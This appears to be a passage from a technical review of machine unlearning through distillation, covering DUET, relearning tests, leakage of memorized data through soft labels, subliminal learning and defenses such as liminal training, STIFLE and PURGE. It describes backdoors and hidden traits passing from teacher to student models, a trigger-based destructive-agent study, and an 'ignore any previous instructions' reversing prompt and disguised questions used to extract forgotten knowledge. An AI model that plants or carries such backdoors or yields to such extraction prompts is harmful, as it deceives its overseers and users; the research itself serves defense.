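The student learns to match the teacher's raw logits, rather than its probabilities, at only the first token of the answer. Zhong and colleagues reason that this token largely decides whether an answer becomes a refusal. Retain questions go through the same steps, since the instruction should hardly affect answers on other topics. The method needs only questions, not answers. For Harry Potter, 100 forget questions and a smaller amount of retain text came to just over 2,200 tokens.

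The next table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B. The forget and retain scores measure overlap with the correct answers, and MMLU is accuracy in percent. For the last column, each model also received a prompt to ignore any previous instructions.

| Model | Forget | Retain | MMLU | Forget, with reversing prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 | 40.59 |
| Prompted teacher | 4.52 | 80.09 | 61.46 | 37.62 |
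| DUET student | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 | 7.27 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 33.62 | 80.28 | 59.47 | – |

The student forgets nearly as much as its teacher and loses nothing on MMLU. In another model, Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous knowledge fell from 63.70% to 29.40% in biology and from 43.68% to 26.60% in cybersecurity, both close to guessing. However, the teacher's cybersecurity instruction was to refuse every question about computer security, including harmless ones. Losing those harmless answers would barely change an average over MMLU's 57 subjects.

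The reversing prompt restored almost all of the teacher's knowledge and very little of the student's. This shows that distillation put the refusal into the weights, but the test is easy for the student because its prompt contained no instruction to cancel. A harder test presented the forget questions as academic research or as help with fan fiction. The DUET student still revealed the information in 35.62% of these attacks, slightly less than the three other methods in the comparison. Zhong and colleagues give no rate for the original model or for one that doesn't know the books, so some of these successes may come from lucky guesses or a lenient judge, but a good deal of the knowledge probably remains.

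The overlap score should be interpreted with care. In a control experiment, the teacher was instructed only to shorten its answers, with no mention of Harry Potter. The forget score of the student distilled from it still fell from 39.99 to 27.58, which is lower than NPO's score in the table.

### When a prompted teacher stops helping

A teacher that refuses correctly can still give poor targets for the rest of an answer. Pang and colleagues examined this using TOFU's fictional authors. In their setup, the student writes its own answer, and a prompted teacher supplies target probabilities at each token. The teacher refuses when asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. But if the student has already begun a factual answer, the teacher's prompt lowers the probability of the next factual token less and less as the answer goes on, so the later targets help the student complete it.

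Training Llama-2-7B on the first token alone worked badly here. The overlap with the planted answers fell from 0.99 to 0.92 or 0.45, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. This doesn't conflict with DUET's results, because DUET matches raw logits and was tested mainly on knowledge from pretraining. But its first-token shortcut may not work for planted facts.

Pang and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher briefly so that its prompt would keep steering it away from factual answers. The overlap then fell to 0.003, far below a clean model's 0.41. On the 1% task, forget quality was 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The student had learned to refuse, so it is easy to distinguish from a model that never trained on the authors. If a developer used it as a teacher, the next student would presumably learn to refuse too.

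Prompts work even less well when the information comes from an image. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, asked a model about the people in photos. The best of three written instructions lowered the overlap with private answers only from 0.571 to 0.458. When they also added noise to the image shown to the teacher, the overlap was 0.109. A student distilled from a teacher set up this way had an overlap of 0.200 on the original images.

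### Distilling an over-unlearned teacher

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues replaced the prompted teacher with one that had unlearned Harry Potter by gradient ascent. The row for the prompted teacher in the appendix table differs slightly from the main results.

| Source of the student's targets | Forget | Retain | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted teacher | 4.86 | 78.33 | 61.52 |
| Gradient-ascent teacher, forget and retain questions | 19.54 | 42.86 | 54.53 |
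| Gradient-ascent teacher, forget questions only | 20.32 | 77.82 | 57.55 |
| Gradient-ascent, NPO and prompted teachers, averaged | 10.28 | 58.58 | 45.43 |

When the student copied the gradient-ascent teacher on retain questions, its retain score fell by about half. When it copied the teacher only on forget questions, most of that damage disappeared, though its MMLU score still fell by about four points. This is direct evidence that the choice of distillation text affects how much damage a student inherits.

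The students also forgot less than their teachers. In the main results, models unlearned by gradient ascent had a forget score of zero, but the students here scored about 20. A collapsed model's logits may contain little information about a sensible reply, so copying them at one position only partly displaces the student's original answers.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that over-unlearned teachers whose general ability has collapsed are unsuitable for distillation. The loss of general ability seems to matter more than the depth of forgetting. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, GradDiff pushed the probability of Korean text far below a uniform guess but preserved the teacher's English, and the student distilled from that teacher resisted relearning well. The comparison isn't exact, because that student was fresh and learned from whole texts. A fresh student of a collapsed teacher would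 probably do even worse than the students in the table.

### The missing relearning test

In both Divergence Decoding and DUET, the student starts from the original model's weights, which contain the knowledge to be forgotten. The same is true of several newer methods, including *CUSE* (2026), which extends prompted teachers to models that handle images. The Korean and arithmetic experiments showed that a student that starts this way can relearn quickly.

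Neither study reports a relearning test. Repeated sampling, reversing prompts and disguised questions all leave the weights fixed, so they can miss suppressed knowledge. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a relearning test on TOFU, in which models unlearned by gradient ascent, by NPO or by training on "I don't know" answers all quickly regained the planted facts. Training on "I don't know" answers is the closest of these methods to DUET, whose student also learns to decline.

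A developer could instead distil either steered teacher into a fresh student. Divergence Decoding looks like the better candidate, because its outputs on TOFU come close to a clean model's, whereas a prompted teacher mostly teaches the student to refuse. Divergence Decoding's helper models would have to run over all the distillation text, not just the forget set.

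## What can pass through outputs that look clean

A fresh student can learn about forgotten material only from its teacher's outputs, but keeping the material out of those outputs may not protect the student. Teachers have passed on memorized answers, preferences and skills through outputs that contained no visible sign of them. When tested, all of those teachers still showed the trait they passed on. No published experiment seems to test whether a teacher can pass something on this way after unlearning it, so the risk for decontaminated teachers is only an inference.

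### Memorized answers in soft labels

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) asked whether a student can learn memorized answers that are missing from its own training data. They had a teacher memorize inputs with random labels, so that no label gave any clue to another. They then trained the student on some of these inputs with the teacher's soft labels (its probabilities for every possible label) and tested it on the rest.

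In the experiment closest to a real language model, a GPT-2 teacher memorized 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. Three GPT-2 students trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences. They correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2%, respectively, of the sequences they had never trained on. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

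The simplest case, logistic regression with two classes, shows how this can happen. The model multiplies each of d input numbers by its own weight and adds the results to get a logit, whose sign gives the class. Such a model can memorize up to about 2d random labels. Suppose d is 1,000 and the teacher has memorized 1,500 labels. A student that gets the exact logits for 80% of the inputs has 1,200 linear equations for 1,000 unknown weights. It can solve for the teacher's weights and so reproduce the labels of the other 300 inputs. Those 300 labels could not be predicted from the other 1,200 labels alone, because all the labels are random.

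With fewer equations than weights, the student can't recover the teacher exactly but can still do better than chance. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments with small neural networks, some students only memorized the soft labels and did somewhat better than chance on the remaining inputs. Others matched the teacher on every input, and their accuracy jumped suddenly to 100% during training. None of the GPT-2 students matched their teacher this fully.

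The leak depends on the small probabilities. At a low temperature, soft labels contain little beyond the top answer, and the leak disappears. Setting the smallest probabilities to zero also lowered accuracy on the remaining inputs. Storing only the probabilities of the teacher's top few tokens, as many developers do to save space, might therefore reduce this kind of leak.

A student that matches its teacher also fails where the teacher fails. In another experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová trained a teacher on 30% of all sums modulo 113 (where the count returns to zero after 112) and stopped after it had memorized them but before it had learned the general rule. With a high temperature and enough soft labels, its students recovered sums that the teacher had memorized but they hadn't trained on. Like the teacher, they failed on the other sums. If unlearning has really changed a teacher's answer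 to a question, a student that copies the teacher this closely should get the changed answer.

### Why distilled students memorize less text

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring result with real text. They fine-tuned a teacher on a million web passages, then used the same passages to distill it into a smaller, pretrained student. They counted a passage as memorized if a model given the first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model of the student's size directly on the passages.

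| Model family | Distilled student | Direct fine-tuning | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |

In the Pythia family, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the directly fine-tuned model had not. The student inherited 18 of them. Most of what the student memorized was repetitive, easily compressed text that the other two models had also memorized.

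Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the softer targets. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the actual next token a high probability even when it can't predict the text well, while distillation lets it stay unsure. The temperature of 2 probably contributes. The teacher's predictions are nearly certain on a passage it has memorized, so without a temperature they would hardly differ from ordinary training targets. With two candidate tokens, a temperature of 2 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.91. Higher temperatures reduced memorization further.

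The two studies are compatible because they compare students with different baselines. Behrens and Zdeborová's students learned more than a model with no access to the answers, while Borkar and colleagues' students memorized less than a model trained directly on the text. The GPT-2 students were also as large as their teacher and made 200 passes over a small dataset, whereas the Pythia student had about a ninth as many weights as its teacher and made four passes over a million passages. In addition, a student that had learned a fact from a passage but not its exact wording would not count as having memorized the passage.

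The studies also differ on which kind of distillation leaks more. In the experiments with random labels, only soft labels revealed anything about the remaining inputs. With web text, sequence distillation passed on 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorized, and logit distillation passed on 18. These counts are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that Borkar and colleagues prompted the teacher with the opening of every passage, so it wrote out its memorized passages and the student trained on them. A decontaminated teacher that no longer writes such passages would not leak them this way.

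They then removed the 706 passages that the student had memorized from the distillation text and distilled again from the same teacher. The new student memorized only four passages, none of them among the 706. So the teacher passed on hardly any exact wording through other text, although it had trained on all of the removed passages. A developer can also predict which passages to remove. A simple classifier that used only how well a passage compresses and how well the teacher predicts it caught every memorized passage in the test set. It would wrongly flag roughly 2,000 in a million passages, which a developer could easily do without.

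### Subliminal learning

Facts and passages are specific things to look for, but Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can also acquire a general preference from text unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, *Nature*, 2026).

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the number-sequence experiment. The experimenter tells a teacher "You are obsessed with cats" and asks it to continue sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on the resulting numbers sometimes acquires the obsession. When asked for its favorite animal, it may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, but it did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

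Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a student and teacher that started from the same weights. A simplified version uses the squared difference between their outputs as the loss. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J lists how much each output changes with each weight. One training step of size η changes the student's weights by

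step = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

step · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student's training step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards a teacher that favours cats.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student gains every trait the teacher has. For example, a model might have two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the teacher's weights higher than the student's by 0.2 and 0.1. On the input (1, 3), the outputs differ by 0.5, and with η = 0.1 the student's weights change by 0.05 and 0.15. On the input (1, −3), the outputs differ by −0.1, and the weights change by −0.01 and 0.03. The overlap with the teacher's change is still positive, but the first weight moves away from the teacher's. If the trait depended only on that weight, this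 step would weaken the trait.

In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on all the others, so the argument holds only while the student's weights are close to the teacher's. A freshly initialized student's weights are far from its teacher's, so the theorem doesn't apply, but that doesn't rule out transfer.

Results vary a lot even with shared weights. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a biased teacher paraphrased unrelated text, and transfer was strong for two of five animal preferences, weak for two and absent for the fifth. If the first student acquires a trait, later generations may keep it for some time, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports only slow decay when each student teaches the next.

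### Skills, backdoors and cheating

An unlearned teacher is more likely to have lost facts or a skill than a preference such as a love of owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether subliminal learning can transfer a skill that the student completely lacks. They created a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50,000 examples of its behavior. This teacher then wrote word lists and answers to general instructions, and they discarded every output that contained a digit or a word used in the task prompt.

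A student with the same starting weights trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, again without digits or task words. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data. Another student trained on the sampled text instead, and its predictions explained 0%, though it did learn to answer with four numbers, which the untrained model almost never did.

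Logit distillation therefore transferred a skill that the text alone did not. But the student did only somewhat better than the linear formula, and the effect was weaker with two other random networks.

Sampled text was enough to improve a skill the student already had. Before distillation, the Qwen model counted letters correctly in 27.3% of tests. After it trained on answers to unrelated instructions from a model that counted better, its accuracy rose to 44.1%. When the experimenters fine-tuned only the attention layers of both models, the student's accuracy reached 59.8%. Training on answers from the original model left accuracy at 26.6%. An unlearned skill might transfer in the same way if the student's starting weights still contain part of it, as they would if a developer distilled a decontaminated teacher into a copy of itself.

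Text can also transfer a backdoor if there is enough of it. Mansurov and colleagues found that their refusal backdoors passed mainly through logits. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After logit distillation on 90,000 number sequences, students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A student trained on sampled text reached 17.0% at its best, but needed 4.5 million sequences. For this text, they also kept only the half of the teacher's answers that differed most from the original model's, which a developer would have no reason to do.

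*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found no such transfer from teachers that had learned to take destructive actions only after a trigger phrase. The amount of data might explain the difference. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that using more data can make a teacher's hidden traits easier to recover. A small experiment that finds no leak is therefore weak evidence about a student trained on billions of tokens.

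### Shared starting weights help but are not required

If subliminal learning needed shared starting weights, distilling into a fresh student would prevent it. Several results seemed to support the need for shared weights. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from their Qwen letter counter. The Nemotron model scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for a control, although it could learn the task from direct training.

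Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction, and a student trained on numbers the model generates learns a similar shift. The shift's effect on numbers differs from model to model. Shifting Qwen's activations in the direction for a trait usually made Qwen better at predicting its own biased outputs, while doing the same to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

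Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the requirement directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small Pythia models that differ in one respect at a time. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them generate number sequences and trained students on the sequences. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

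| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

It would be rare for more than 5% of students to exceed every control by chance, so the preference transferred in every row. But the typical gain was many times larger when teacher and student were the same model. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. This kind of transfer therefore does not require shared weights, though they make it much stronger.

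Some of the signal was just how often the teacher chose certain numbers. Tang and colleagues kept only the frequencies of the first numbers that the teacher chose and drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models. A student can learn these frequencies without having its teacher's weights.

With logit distillation, shared weights gave no consistent advantage. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the text never mentioned bears. The preference was visible in the probabilities, because the teacher placed words related to its favorite animal among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did. When Tang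 and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and between Pythia models of different sizes it almost vanished. So most of the transfer between different models was an ordinary leak through the probabilities, as with the data-centre location in the earlier example.

Lack of training may protect a fresh student at first. Pythia models that had completed only 2,000 of their 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost no preference from fully trained teachers. By 4,000 steps, students could acquire one. But a fresh student learns nearly everything from its teacher, so it would pass this point early and keep training on the teacher's outputs. Nobody seems to have followed a student from random weights through a full distillation to see when it picks up a trait.

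The training method could matter too. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with LoRA. A fresh student wouldn't use LoRA because it has to learn all its weights. But Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained every weight of a small Pythia model.

### What follows for an unlearned teacher

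The closest direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who distilled unlearned teachers into fresh students using the teachers' logits. The students relearned Korean and arithmetic slowly, so they can't have absorbed much of the forgotten ability. But the experiment didn't test subliminal learning, and its distillation text included the forget data, which may have contributed to the result.

The model with two weights shows why. Both weights are zero in the clean model, and the input (1, 1) stands for a question about a planted fact. Planting raises the first weight to 0.2, so the answer rises from 0 to 0.2. Unlearning then lowers the second weight to −0.2, which brings the answer back to 0 and makes the teacher look clean on this question.

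If we distil this teacher into a clean student using only the unrelated input (1, 0), the teacher outputs 0.2, and the student matches it by raising its first weight to 0.2. On the question, the student then outputs 0.2, the planted answer that the teacher no longer gives. The student has learned the effect of the planting but not the correction. If the distillation text also includes the question, the student has to match the teacher's output of 0 there, so it learns the correction too.

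This example shows only that such a leak is possible. With (0, 1) as the unrelated input, the student would have ended up at −0.2, further from the planted answer than a clean model. Real unlearning changes many weights and also trains on retain data. Still, a developer should probably include questions about the forgotten material in the distillation text, with the teacher's outputs as targets, because otherwise the student would have no examples of the correction.

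Most evidence on subliminal learning comes from teachers whose trait affects almost everything they write. Unlearning a few facts may leave a much fainter trace on unrelated text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also cites a finding that teachers pass on less of a trait when it was fine-tuned into them than when it was given in a prompt, and a teacher learns a planted forget set by fine-tuning. But in an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, small probabilities were enough to transfer a skill. Unlearning methods don't usually include a check of the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text.

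A student could also pass a test right after distillation and change later. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) took a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for owls and copied its running average of past gradients, which the training software keeps between steps, into a student trained on neutral numbers. No weights were copied. The second student's outputs didn't change at first, but as it trained on neutral data, its weights gradually moved away from those of an unaltered copy. Whether the copied average strengthened or weakened the preference for owls depended on the later training data. The experiment used small models and a few training steps. Releasing only the weights leaves the average out, and a developer who plans to continue training the student can reset it first.

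### Defenses

Filtering the text more strictly doesn't seem to help much. In the experiment on destructive agents, a language model checked 1,200 training examples that had already passed a keyword filter and removed one. The students' rate of destructive behavior was 35.5% before this check and 41.8% after. The increase is probably noise, because removing that example changed one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%.

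Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, change the training instead. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty for moving away from the student's original predictions:

L = L_text + λ × KL(p_original ‖ p_student)

λ is 1 during the first of three epochs and then falls steadily to zero. Averaged over five models, students trained on number sequences raised the probability of the teacher's favorite animal by 3.0 points with ordinary training and 0.2 with liminal training. With worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the increase was 3.32 points and 0.85 points respectively. The students still learned the mathematics, gaining 22.2 points in accuracy compared with 23.0. The average hides some variation. Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less in mathematics than with ordinary training, and in Gemma-3-4B the animal's probability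 still rose by 4.14 points. A penalty late in training worked less well than an early one, and paraphrasing the data or freezing some layers was less consistent.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces STIFLE, a method meant to remove a trait without knowing what it is. STIFLE has one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks and fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each. The trait should change the weights similarly each time, while the changes from learning useful skills should vary from task to task. STIFLE therefore looks for the direction in which the average weight change across tasks is large compared with its variance.

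Suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the trait scores higher. The developer can then subtract the trait's direction from the student's update, or exaggerate it to see what it does. When Egan and colleagues exaggerated it strongly, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

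STIFLE was tested on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, with the direction estimated from nine tasks and removed from a tenth. In every reported case, some strength of removal eliminated the preference without harming the task. The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find, so someone has to interpret the result.

Neither defense suits a randomly initialized student. Liminal training would keep the student's predictions close to those of a random network, and STIFLE needs several students that start from the same trained model. The defenses could help a developer who distils into a pretrained model that never trained on the forget set. Even then, STIFLE might miss a forgotten fact about one author, because such a fact is unlikely to affect every task in the same way.

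A developer who decontaminates a teacher has the advantage of knowing what to look for. They could measure how often names from the forget set appear among the teacher's likely tokens on unrelated text and compare that with the rate for a clean model. They could also leave those tokens out of the distillation loss, as Tang and colleagues did with animal names. Nobody appears to have tried either method on an unlearned teacher.

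### Exact removal with PURGE

A developer can use the exact-removal method mentioned earlier instead of testing for traces. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* calls this method PURGE. It builds on SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions. To delete an example, SISA retrains only the model that used it.

In ordinary distillation, all the teacher models label the student's data together, so every part of the student depends on every teacher. PURGE avoids this by assigning each teacher model to just one part of the student.

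For example, a student model might have two parts and four teachers. Part A learns from teachers 1 and 2, and part B learns from teachers 3 and 4. The developer splits part A's training data into two chunks. Teacher 1 alone labels the first chunk, and teachers 1 and 2 label the second together. The developer trains part A on the first chunk, saves a copy of part A, and then trains it on both chunks.

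Now someone asks for the deletion of a record that teacher 2 trained on:

1. Retrain teacher 2 without the record.
2. Have teachers 1 and 2 label the second chunk again.
3. Restore part A to the copy saved after the first chunk.
4. Train it on both chunks with the new labels.

Part B never learned from teacher 2, so it stays as it is. If the record had belonged to teacher 1, part A would have had to start over.

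If one pass over a chunk counts as one unit of work, training each part takes three units, one for the first stage and two for the second. Retraining the whole student takes six. With PURGE, a deletion from teacher 2 takes two units and one from teacher 1 takes three, an average of 2.5, so PURGE is 2.4 times as fast. In general, with N student parts, c teachers for each part and r training stages per chunk, the speed-up is

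N × (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

which is always at least N. With 32 teachers and 32 student parts, the measured speed-up was about 32.

The experiments used only image classifiers. With 32 parts, the PURGE student recognized 97.16% of handwritten digits and 83.09% of house numbers, almost the same as a SISA student without PURGE's restrictions (97.08% and 83.44%). But splitting the data can itself lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the combined teachers reached only 30.5% and the students 26% to 27%, far below what a single network of the same type normally achieves. A language model split into 32 parts would probably lose a lot of ability too, and each answer would require running all 32.

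PURGE guarantees that the student is equivalent to one trained without the deleted records, which no test of an unlearned teacher can establish. The guarantee covers only the records that someone identifies, and the method saves more work when fewer teachers were trained on them. The song lyrics that Jha and colleagues traced appeared in at least 147 documents. If those documents were spread at random over 32 teachers, on average fewer than one teacher would be unaffected, so the developer would have to retrain almost the whole student.
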